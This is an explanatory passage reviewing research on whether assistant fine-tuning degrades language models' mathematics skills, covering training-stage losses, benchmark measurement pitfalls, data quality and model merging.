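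Developers train their assistants differently, on data that covers many subjects at once and usually includes a lot of mathematics, so the model continues to train on old skills while it learns new ones. Two models in the study by Harmon and colleagues suggest how much this matters. Both were made by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning written by other models. Nvidia's model was trained only on programming problems, while OpenThinker3 was trained on a broader mix that included mathematics.

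| Training data | Multiple-choice mathematics: lost | Gained | Written mathematics: lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming only | 16.6 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 15.8 |
| Broader mix | 4.1 | 14.7 | 1.7 | 38.7 |

The programming model did clearly worse on multiple-choice mathematics, but part of the drop was due to format, because it sometimes put its answers inside computer code. The comparison isn't controlled, because the amount of data and the teachers also differed. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the losses across all the models with large amounts of reasoning training, but broader data tended to go with less forgetting.

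The scale of a developer's mixture is easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released along with the training data (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Before any assistant training, the developers trained the base model on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve its mathematics, programming and general knowledge. These tokens included some instructions and chains of thought, so the later assistant training differed less from what came before.

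*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the next steps for the 7-billion-parameter version. The chat assistant started from a version already trained to reason, rather than directly from the base model, and then learned from about 2.2 million examples and about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. A team that fine-tunes a model on one dataset of a few hundred thousand conversations has none of these safeguards.

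The models Harmon and colleagues tested were also a selected group, because developers chose which ones to release. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage of assistant training several times with different settings, and developers presumably discard the runs that damage important skills. The results from Harmon and colleagues are a fair guide to the assistants people use, but they probably understate how often a training run damages such skills.

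### Losses between training stages

Comparing a finished assistant with its base model can hide a loss that occurs during training, because a model may improve greatly at mathematics in one stage and lose a little of that gain in the next. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Alibaba, 2025) documents such a case.

The larger Qwen3 models went through four stages of assistant training:

1. The team trained the model on long chains of thought for problems with checkable answers.
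2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems improved its reasoning.
3. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to answer directly as well, without a long chain of thought. The data for this mode covered mathematics, programming, creative writing, role-play and other tasks.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task improved instruction following and the use of tools, among other things.

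The report gives the 32-billion-parameter model's thinking-mode scores after each of the last three stages. In this mode, the model writes a long chain of thought before answering. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit rules.

| Test | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
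| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

A Qwen model, one of the leading models of its time, showed the pattern that worries people about chat training. Its chat score rose by seven points, while its mathematics and programming scores fell by two or three. The Qwen team suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised ability to handle hard problems, but they accepted the loss in exchange for a more versatile model.

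The loss is small, however. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a drop of 2.4 points is less than one problem per attempt on average. By comparison, stage 2 alone raised the largest Qwen3 model's AIME score from 70.1 to 85.1. LiveCodeBench scores also fell in both stages, so the AIME drop is less likely to be chance.

The team's explanation is only a conjecture, because they didn't train a version without the general tasks. Most of the AIME drop came in stage 3, when the model was also learning a second way of answering, which could have caused the drop instead. Stage 4 raised the AIME score in the direct mode from 28.5 to 31.0. If general training simply eroded mathematical skill, scores should have fallen in both modes.

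The loss happened even though the team used the stage 2 model's own solutions for the thinking half of the stage 3 data, so that the extra fine-tuning would not harm the model.

Two developers reported similar problems in 2026. One of them was the Chinese company Z.ai. Its paper *GLM-5* (2026) warns that training for one goal after another can gradually degrade earlier skills. The team therefore added a final stage in which saved versions of the model from earlier stages act as its teachers.

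Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes skills that rose and fell as the team added more kinds of training task. The team had ordered the training stages to limit forgetting, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. Some reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers shortened the model's chains of thought, which could hurt its mathematics. Training on human preferences could make it worse at following instructions. Nvidia added a stage with several teacher models to restore the balance between skills.

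These reports are weaker evidence about synthetic instruction data than they may seem, because most of the training they describe is reinforcement learning. Only Qwen3's third stage resembles the fine-tuning in the Magpie experiments. In Nvidia's account, tasks with checkable answers harmed mathematics, which doesn't fit the idea that chat is the cause. A more likely common cause is that any stage can weaken skills it doesn't train, or trains in a different form.

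### Models that are good at both

Olmo 3 is an example of the opposite result. Ettinger and colleagues trained its reasoning version by supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, and report gains at each stage. This describes the overall results and leaves room for a small dip on an individual test. But the finished model is strong at both mathematics and chat, as their comparison of open models shows:

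| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus Instruct 70B | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| Olmo 2 Instruct 32B | 4.6 | 38.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.7 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15.7 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28.9 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 70.3 | 26.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 80.6 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B Think | 86.3 | 80.9 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.6, which shows that a model of this size can have both skills and that any trade-off between them must be small or avoidable. It doesn't prove that chat training helps mathematics, because newer models tend to be better at everything.

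The two exceptions are Qwen2.5 32B, which has the highest chat score in the table but solves few AIME problems, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, which learned mainly from long reasoning and is good at mathematics but poor at chat. Each model is good at what its developers emphasised, which is easier to explain by the content of the training data than by a conflict between the skills.

It is much harder to find out how developers get both. The Qwen3 report lists the kinds of task in the stage 3 data but doesn't give their shares. Developers describe their remedies more often than they publish tests of them. DeepSeek-V4's developers combine several specialised teachers in one joint stage, while GLM-5's train in sequence and restore lost skills at the end. According to *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), neither company's report compares the two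 approaches. Outsiders can at least run the missing experiments on Olmo 3 themselves, for example by removing the mathematics from the published mixture and retraining the model.

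## How much of the loss is a measurement effect?

Several of the losses described so far are small. The Qwen3 model's AIME score fell by 2.4 points, and the Magpie-Pro student scored 2.7 points below its substitute base on GSM8K. A score can change by that much without any change in skill, because it also depends on the prompt, the rule for extracting the final answer, the number of attempts and the choice of test questions. Changing the extraction rule alone can shift a score by more than 30 points.

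### Prompts with and without worked examples

A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, perhaps with an instruction to think step by step. A few-shot prompt puts some solved problems first, which helps a base model by showing what kind of text should follow. According to the RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, researchers had all moved to zero-shot prompts by early 2025 and now rarely give worked examples to tuned models. If a paper compares a base model's few-shot score with an assistant's zero-shot score, the prompts differ as well as the models.

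Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested 16 models, eight base models and their tuned versions, under both conditions. Each model had 20 attempts at every problem, and one correct attempt was enough (pass@20). These are the GSM8K scores:

| Model | Zero-shot: tuned | Zero-shot: base | Eight examples: tuned | Eight examples: base |
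|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.84 | 86.50 | 85.82 | 83.25 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.02 | 86.50 | 90.07 | 93.25 |
| Llama-3-3B | 61.86 | 56.71 | 81.27 | 73.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.93 | 97.65 | 96.06 | 92.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.02 | 97.72 | 97.42 | 96.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 58.15 | 90.82 | 91.51 | 95.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.90 | 96.59 | 95.83 | 97.12 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.63 | 98.86 | 95.83 | 97.88 |

Without examples in the prompt, the tuned Llama-3-70B scored 32.67 points below its base model. With eight examples, the gap fell to 3.86 points, and half of the tuned models scored higher than their base models. Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models rely more on particular prompting patterns than on intrinsic reasoning.

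The zero-shot scores of the tuned models are hard to believe, though. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion. Kimi-K2 solved 94.2% of the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 67.6% of these school word problems.

Other teams also got much higher scores from similar models. In *ZeroEval*, Lin (2024) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct one attempt at each problem, without examples, and it scored 93.03. In Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 70-billion-parameter model scored 86.9 on school problems translated into several languages, also without examples. A score of 58.15 after 20 attempts probably reflects a fault in the test.

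### Uneven conditions

Munjal and colleagues also generated the answers differently for the two groups. For base models they used a branching method from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024), which starts one answer from each of the most likely first tokens and then continues each answer with the most likely next token at every step. The method can uncover reasoning that a base model's default answer lacks. In one GSM8K example, a valid chain of thought appeared only when the answer started from the tenth-ranked first token.

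The tuned models instead answered 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0.05 most of the attempts will be nearly identical, which can greatly lower pass@20. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, but only a 20% chance if all 20 attempts are the same.

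The answer formats also differed. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, while a small language model extracted the base models' answers from free text. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), instructions to follow a long JSON template lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on hard mathematics problems by 26 points. But Lin also required JSON, so the requirement alone can't explain Llama-3-70B's low score. Munjal and colleagues repaired malformed JSON automatically, but they don't report how many answers remained unreadable.

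Some of the study's other numbers look wrong. On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama-3-3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh. The base Qwen3-0.6B with one worked example has the same scores in all seven categories as the base Qwen3-8B with no examples. Different models would hardly ever produce such matches, so the tables probably contain copying errors.

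The study is therefore poor evidence that tuning damages mathematical skill. The results with eight examples are more plausible and show little overall difference between tuned and base models, even though the sampling favoured the base models. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try the same sampling method on both groups and leave this to future work.

### Finding the answer in the text

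A grading program must find the final answer before checking it. On GSM8K, a strict rule looks for a number after a particular marker, while a flexible rule usually takes the last number in the text. *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing text for language models, reports that the unmodified Phi-3.5-mini scores 37% under the strict rule and 75% under the flexible one.

Either rule can distort a comparison between models. *vSkipper* (2026) compares a modified model with its base. The modified model tended to add a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, so the flexible rule extracted 95 as the answer. The strict rule failed to extract about a fifth of the base model's answers. The modified model scored 5.53 points below its base under the flexible rule and 5.31 points above it under the strict one. The paper applies the strict rule to both models and uses the flexible rule only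 where the strict one finds nothing.

Even for strong models, a poor rule for extracting answers can create a large gap in scores. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.8% on GSM8K and Claude 3 Opus scored 80.2% when an automatic rule extracted the answers. When people extracted them, the scores were 95.2% and 95.5%.

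Competition problems add another difficulty because their answers are often formulas that can be written in several ways. Munjal and colleagues graded MATH-500 with two programs. The tuned Qwen3-14B was 10.8 points behind its base under one program and 0.8 points behind under the other. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 12.4 points under the first program and zero under the second. But the second program could also be wrong. In one case that the team checked by hand, it rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction.

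These failures matter for chat training because it changes how a model presents its answers. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) applied preference tuning to a Mistral-7B assistant, using only the easiest-to-learn half of the answer pairs. The model's GSM8K score fell from 40.71 to 14.48. They found that it often gave the correct answer in a conversational form that the grader didn't accept. The prompt included five worked examples, which presumably showed the required format, but the model often didn't follow it.

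Gao and colleagues also blame the missing harder pairs, because those often involved mathematics. Training on the easiest 60% of the pairs brought the score back up to 28.58, but this doesn't separate the two causes, since the extra pairs could have helped with either mathematics or format. Counting the correct answers that the grader rejected would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report that count. The problem also seems to depend on the model, since the same method changed the scores of three other models by less than two points.

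Xu and colleagues took their version of GSM8K from the same public leaderboard, so the Magpie students may have lost some points in this way. However, this is unlikely to explain most of their gap to Meta's assistant. The Magpie-Air student learned its style of answering from that assistant, yet it scored 19 points lower. It may have been worse at adopting the format of the examples, but that difference would have to be very large to explain the gap.

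Ignoring a required format is still a fault, and it matters to anyone who passes a model's answers to another program. But it is a failure to follow instructions, so adding more mathematics to the training data may not be the best remedy.

### The number of attempts

Researchers estimate pass@k by sampling n answers to a problem, of which c are correct, and calculating the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a correct one:

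pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With k = 1, the formula gives the share of correct answers, which matters to a user who asks once. With a large k, it shows whether the model can reach a correct answer at all.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 (the chance that a single attempt solves a problem) while lowering its pass@20 (the chance that at least one of 20 attempts does). Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 40% of its attempts. Its average pass@1 is 40% and its pass@20 is almost 100%. If, after training, it always solves one problem and never solves the other, both averages become 50%. A paper that measures pass@1 could then correctly report a gain of ten points, while a paper that measures pass@20 could correctly report a loss of about 50.

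In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), researchers trained the Llama-3-8B base model on 12,000 competition problems to give answers without reasoning steps. With each further pass through the data, pass@1 rose, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 or more attempts fell. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) offers a likely reason. The study sampled 100 solutions to every GSM8K test problem from Gemma-2-2B and found that the solutions grew more alike with longer fine-tuning, until the model put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning.

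A large k can also hide a real difference. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a small Qwen assistant on GSM8K in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on its own shortest correct solutions. The reinforcement-learning model scored 63.4% at pass@1 and the fine-tuned model scored 57.1%, but at pass@32 they scored 96.9% and 97.2%.

The team then tested both models on 100 of the harder MATH-500 problems. The reinforcement learning model again scored higher at pass@1, but the assistant that both were trained from did at least as well as either. Reinforcement learning had left the assistant's score about the same, and fine-tuning had lowered it by about three points. The reinforcement learning model was therefore ahead because it had lost less skill, which the team could not have seen without testing the starting model.

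### Sampling error

The 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set are a sample of all the school problems someone could have written, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard statistics. For a score p on n questions, with one answer to each, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 50% score on GSM8K is √(0.25/1,319), or about 1.4 points. When two scores come from independent tests, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 1.9 points here. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. Two GSM8K scores near 50% must therefore differ by at least about 3.8 points to be significantly different.

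The table applies this calculation to the Magpie-Pro student.

| Magpie-Pro compared with | Difference in points | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.80 | 1.9 | 12.9 |
| Magpie-Pro plus booster | 15.16 | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| Magpie-Air | 4.32 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the substitute base | 2.72 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| ShareGPT | 0.75 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Chance can't explain the gap to Meta's assistant or the effect of the booster. The gap to ShareGPT is only ten questions, too small to be meaningful. Magpie-Air's lead just passes the threshold, but Xu and colleagues' results allow dozens of such comparisons, and a few would pass by chance. AIME is much noisier, with a standard error of about seven points for a score near 80% on one attempt at each of its 30 problems.

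Comparisons between two models are more sensitive when both answer the same questions, since they tend to miss the same ones. Miller recommends taking the standard error of the question-by-question differences. For example, suppose that after training, a model misses 100 GSM8K questions it used to answer correctly and correctly answers 160 it used to miss. Its score rises by 4.5 points, with a standard error of 1.2 instead of the 1.9 obtained by treating the two scores as independent. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of such a paired difference is about as large as that of one model's score. On GSM8K, a difference of about 2.7 points would then be enough to distinguish a real change from noise.

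Much of the remaining noise comes from randomness in the model's answers, and averaging over several answers to each question reduces it. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, two models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference. With pairing and averaging, a difference of two to four points is enough.

Standard errors don't account for grading mistakes. The 10.8-point gap for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500 was more than four standard errors wide, yet it almost disappeared with the other grading program.

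### What a sound test would report

Researchers who claim a loss of skill should test both the starting model and the trained one with the same sampling settings, answer format and extraction rule. Testing both models with and without worked examples would show whether the result depends on the prompt. Researchers should also report how many answers the grader could not read and check a sample of the rejected answers by hand.

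A paper should report pass@1 as its main result, averaged over several answers to each question, along with the difference from the starting model and the paired standard error of that difference. If it also reports pass@k, the attempts must vary enough to count as separate attempts. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this can change the score itself. Publishing the result for every question would let others repeat the analysis, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such comparisons. If the claim is about a dataset, researchers should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models.

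The test must also be large enough to detect the loss. By Wang's rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point loss requires about 4,900 questions when scores are near 50% and the model answers each question once. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so a team looking for a loss that small needs to sample several answers per question or use more than one test.

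## Do poor solutions or excessive training explain the loss?

Some of the reported losses disappear under careful testing, but others remain. A shortage of mathematics items appeared to be one cause in the Magpie experiments, and researchers have also proposed poor solutions in the data and excessive training. Poor solutions can clearly damage a strong model, although correct ones sometimes do too. The evidence on long training is more mixed, because some scores rise and then fall while others fall early and recover.

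### The same problems with different solutions

To test the effect of the solutions, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same base models on four datasets of about 20,000 items each. Three of the datasets contained the same mathematics problems:

- For the long solutions, the assistant Qwen3-32B wrote a long chain of thought and then a clean step-by-step summary. The team kept only solutions with a correct final answer.
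- The short solutions were the same texts without the chain of thought, so only the summary remained.
- The NuminaMath solutions came from people. They were typically short, and some skipped steps.

The fourth dataset contained long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model went through its dataset eight times. These are the results for Qwen3-14B-Base:

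| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 0.53 |
| Long solutions | 95.1 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 68.9 | 1.42 |
| Short solutions | 82.4 | 17.0 | 40.3 | 71.7 | 2.11 |
| NuminaMath | 74.8 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 52.8 | −0.45 |
| Countdown | 91.5 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 61.3 | 1.36 |

The chat score is a reward model's average rating of answers to the AlpacaEval instructions, so it isn't a win rate.

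Training on NuminaMath lowered every score in the table. Programming fell by 17 points, which is too much to be chance, though the three-point fall on MATH-500 almost could be. Two other base models, Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B, lost 4.3 and 8.0 points on MATH-500 and even more in programming, and their chat scores also fell. The damage was therefore general, unlike in the Magpie result, where the chat score was unusually high.

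The harmful solutions were also written by humans. Short model-written solutions to the same problems raised the MATH-500 score to 82.4. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to quality, but the two datasets also differ in wording and layout. A Qwen base model may learn more easily from another Qwen model's text. That can't be the whole explanation, because InternLM, from another developer, scored 57.9 with the short solutions and 45.7 with NuminaMath.

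Some of the programming loss may occur because the model doesn't stop writing. After training on NuminaMath, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 13,800 tokens per programming problem, compared with 1,500 before. A model that writes this much may never finish a program, even if it is still capable of writing one. In mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter model's answers instead became about half as long as the base model's.

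The comparison between long and short solutions is cleaner because they share the same problems and final summaries. After training on the long solutions, which include chains of thought, the model solved 66.0% of the AIME problems and wrote about 17,000 tokens per problem. After training on the short ones, which omit the chains of thought, it solved 17.0%, hardly more than the base model, and wrote about 3,500 tokens per problem. But the short solutions gave the best chat score. Hard mathematics and chat seem to be in some tension here, although training on either dataset improved the model at both.

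Countdown requires only basic arithmetic, yet training on it nearly tripled the AIME score. The model must already have known most of the mathematics it needed. It probably learned from the game to try an approach, check the result and go back if it failed. InternLM, which was much weaker at mathematics to begin with, gained less than one point on MATH-500 from the same data.

Even verified solutions don't help every student model. Training on the long ones lowered Qwen3-1.7B-Base's MATH-500 score from 58.9 to 56.2. That drop could be due to chance, but the larger model gained 17 points. The small model's answers averaged 16,800 tokens, about three times as long as the larger model's. In one example, it found the right candidates early, then repeated the same check dozens of times until it reached the length limit.

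### Why a strong base model can lose from data that helps a weak one

Supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the solutions in its data, whether or not they are better than its own. A model that rarely produces a usable answer cannot get much worse, but one that already solves many problems can decline if the new solutions are shorter or less careful than its own.

*Synthesis by Design* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three base models and six mathematics datasets, each cut to 39,000 items. The researchers built one of the datasets themselves and took the others from earlier work. They tested every model without worked examples in the prompt. The first three columns show GSM8K scores, and the last shows Qwen-2-7B's score on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

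| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2-7B | Qwen-2-7B on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.72 | 7.13 | 67.55 | 46.20 |
| Math-Shepherd | 40.41 | 41.85 | 44.73 | 23.94 |
| MathCoder | 40.26 | 46.25 | 61.87 | 31.16 |
| MathScale | 48.75 | 45.64 | 64.37 | 39.16 |
| MAmmoTH | 60.20 | 59.51 | 74.68 | 40.78 |
| MetaMath | 60.65 | 72.18 | 69.83 | 27.66 |
| The team's own data | 68.31 | 71.34 | 78.01 | 39.70 |

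All six datasets greatly improved Mistral and Llama. Three of them lowered Qwen's GSM8K score, and all six lowered its MATH score, by 5 to 22 points.

However, much of the contrast comes from the low baseline scores. *Synthesis by Design* attributes the low scores of the Mistral and Llama base models to their limited ability to follow instructions. Fu and colleagues tested the Mistral-7B base model using a public leaderboard's procedure, with worked examples in the prompt, and it scored 39.95 on GSM8K instead of 8.72. Compared with that 39.95, Math-Shepherd and MathCoder did not improve Mistral's score.

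The Llama-3.1-8B base model, used earlier as a substitute for Llama-3-8B, scored 50.64 with worked examples. Llama-3-8B scored lower than that after training on three of the datasets, the same three that lowered Qwen's GSM8K score. This comparison mixes two versions of Llama and two kinds of prompt, so it only suggests that the weaker models mainly learned to answer in the expected form, which Qwen could already do. The same data may have been mediocre for all three models.

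Incorrect arithmetic is an unlikely cause of Qwen's loss, at least with the team's own data. To make a new problem, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate an existing solution into a program that calculated one step per line. They then changed the program, for example by adding a step, and ran it to get the correct intermediate results. Claude turned the new program back into a problem and a solution, and GPT-4o checked them. Training on this data still lowered Qwen's MATH score by 6.5 points.

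The team blames catastrophic forgetting. After Qwen was trained on their data, its answers to 9.1% of the MATH problems and 2.5% of the GSM8K problems went from right to wrong. The MATH figure is larger than the net loss of 6.5 points, which the team sees as support for their explanation. But the difference only means that Qwen also newly solved about 2.6% of the MATH problems, and the count doesn't show why other answers became wrong.

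Their comparison of individual answers is more informative, though they show only one pair. The base model's answer was longer and drew on background knowledge, while the trained model's answer dealt only with the immediate problem. The team suggests that training suppressed the model's tendency to recall relevant mathematics. Solutions also became much shorter after training on NuminaMath, which fits this idea.

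The team's checks may have removed useful material. When the team restored the rejected items, increasing the data from 39,000 to about 100,000 items, Mistral's MATH score rose from 16.90 to 18.62 and Llama's from 19.70 to 22.66. Both models' GSM8K scores fell by less than a point. GPT-4o had rejected many of the items for describing implausible situations, such as a person eating far too much food, even though their calculations were sound. The larger amount of data could also explain the MATH gains.

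Poor solutions do not convincingly explain the Magpie result. The teacher for Magpie-Air scored 71.72 on GSM8K, so most of its solutions to similar problems should have been correct. If copying the teacher's mistakes were the only problem, the student should have scored close to its teacher, but it scored 19 points lower.

### Refusals in the data

An older version of the quality argument concerns refusals, in which an assistant declines to answer. In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) combined conversations from their own chatbot app with a public dataset, and trained Llama-2-7B on the combined data with and without the refusals.

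| Test | Base model | With refusals | Without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP (reading with simple arithmetic) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

Removing the refusals improved all four scores. The reported 33% gain in programming amounts to only five HumanEval problems. The gains on MMLU and DROP are more convincing because those tests have thousands of questions. The study has no dedicated mathematics test.

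Removing the refusals also cut the data by about a third, and Bekbayev and colleagues did not try removing a random third instead. They had noticed that more than one pass through the data made their models worse, so a shorter run might have helped by itself. Even without refusals, the model scored below its base model in programming and on DROP, so something else in the data or the training must have caused that part of the loss.

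### Scores that rise and then fall

Overfitting means a model learns details of its training data that don't help it on other data. Its training loss keeps falling while its loss on held-out data levels off or rises.

Fu and colleagues investigated why MMLU and BBH scores declined late in their training of Llama-2 on the Tulu V2 mixture. They first tested two familiar explanations on the 7-billion-parameter model. The decline remained when they removed items that an automatic rater had given a low quality score. It also remained when they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text to keep the model from forgetting what it knew.

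These tests are evidence against both explanations but don't rule them out. The rater scored general quality, so it could have passed a well-written solution with a wrong answer. The pretraining text covered many subjects and may have contained little that helps with the questions in MMLU and BBH. Still, the team got a similar result when it penalized changes to the weights that matter most for earlier knowledge. The model's final GSM8K score was 15.77, lower than the 18.50 it reached with ordinary training.

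They then measured the losses. They split the data at random into ten parts, trained on nine of them in turn and kept the tenth for checking. After each part, they calculated

r = reduction in training loss / reduction in validation loss

where the validation loss is the loss on the tenth part. At the start r was about 1, so whatever the model learned also helped with new items. By the end it was nearly 20. The late reductions in training loss came mainly from rare words and symbols. Fu and colleagues conclude that the model was picking up "data biases", meaning patterns peculiar to the training set, and that these damaged its knowledge and reasoning.

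The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but a ratio of 20 can come from small changes in loss. Suppose that early in training both losses fall by 0.2, so r is 1. If the training loss later falls by 0.02 and the validation loss by 0.001, r is 20, although the model is now learning much less overall. A high ratio means that further training has almost stopped helping with new instructions, but it doesn't show that the model is learning anything harmful.

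The damage is inferred from timing, since the ratio rose and the test scores fell during the same training. Other changes may have happened at the same time, such as a drift away from the answer format the tests require.

The table shows the final scores for two of the base models. The last row for each model shows the scores from a method that the team designed to reduce the decline.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
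|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 13.57 | 45.96 | 39.41 |
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary training | 18.50 | 49.74 | 42.78 |
| Llama-2-7B, split and merged | 20.62 | 50.43 | 44.46 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 39.95 | 62.56 | 56.08 |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary training | 38.51 | 62.01 | 59.64 |
| Mistral-7B, split and merged | 43.52 | 62.63 | 60.87 |

Llama-2 declined from its peak but still finished above its base model on all three tests. Mistral, the stronger base model, scored 1.4 points lower on GSM8K after training on the same data, but that drop is about one standard error and could easily be chance. A third base model, Baichuan-2-7B, fell by 2.2 points on MMLU and rose by 4.5 on GSM8K.

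Fu and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights could produce a larger or smaller decline.

### Splitting the data and merging the models

The team's remedy follows from their diagnosis. If every dataset has its own biases, models trained on different parts of the data should share the useful skills but not the biases. The team therefore divided the mixture at random into four parts, trained a separate model on each part from the same base, and averaged the weights:

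θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + θ₄) / 4

where θ₁ to θ₄ are the weights of the four models. The merged model costs no more to run than a single one.

Merging raised the GSM8K score by 2.1 points on Llama-2 and 5.0 points on Mistral, compared with ordinary training. The gain on Mistral is nearly four standard errors by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The merged Llama-2 model also followed instructions slightly better, scoring 5.19 on MT-Bench, the older chat benchmark, compared with 4.86 for the ordinary model.

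For comparison, Fu and colleagues averaged models that had each trained on the full mixture with different settings. On Llama-2, this gave a GSM8K score of 19.03, between the scores for ordinary training and the split version. They argue that such models share more of the same biases, so averaging can't remove them. The 1.6-point difference is too small to be much evidence either way.

The team's evidence that merging removes biases comes from MMLU. All four models made the same mistake on 48.7% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. Each model also made a few mistakes that the other three did not, and the merged model corrected most of these. But averaging tends to cancel individual errors whatever their source, so this doesn't show that the errors came from biases in the data.

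In another experiment, the team grouped items with similar instructions or answers instead of splitting the data at random, which should have given each model more distinctive biases for the averaging to remove. All six ways of grouping gave a lower GSM8K score than the random split, and one gave 14.86, barely above the base model. The grouping probably put most of the mathematics into one or two parts, and averaging weakens a skill that only one model learned just as it weakens a bias.

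The success of merging is consistent with the idea that data biases cause the decline but doesn't establish it. Each of the four models trained on only a quarter of the data, and averaging tends to leave the merged model closer to the base. Either of these could reduce the decline even if biases played no part.

### Scores that fall and then recover

Ren and colleagues found that scores fell and then rose when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions with long chains of thought, so stopping early is not always a sensible precaution. They trained the model three times with different random seeds and tested it along the way. The table shows the averages. One pass through the data took 80 training steps.

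| Point in training | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | Chat score | Tokens per MATH-500 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 | 0.53 | 1,100 |
| Step 20 | 68.2 | 15.5 | 35.6 | −1.94 | 22,700 |
| Step 80 (one pass) | 90.6 | 42.0 | 58.2 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Step 640 (eight passes) | 95.3 | 54.5 | 68.4 | 1.49 | 5,300 |

At step 20, the model seemed to be worse at everything in the table. It had learned to write long answers but not yet to reach a conclusion. Its answers averaged 22,700 tokens and the test cut them off at 32,768, so many must have come close to the limit or hit it. As training continued, the answers became shorter and more accurate.

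After eight passes, the model scored higher than the base model on both mathematics and obeying explicit rules. After one pass, its mathematics score had risen by almost 13 points, but it obeyed explicit rules less often than before training. A team that stopped then would have reached a different but equally misleading conclusion, that training improves one skill at the expense of the other.

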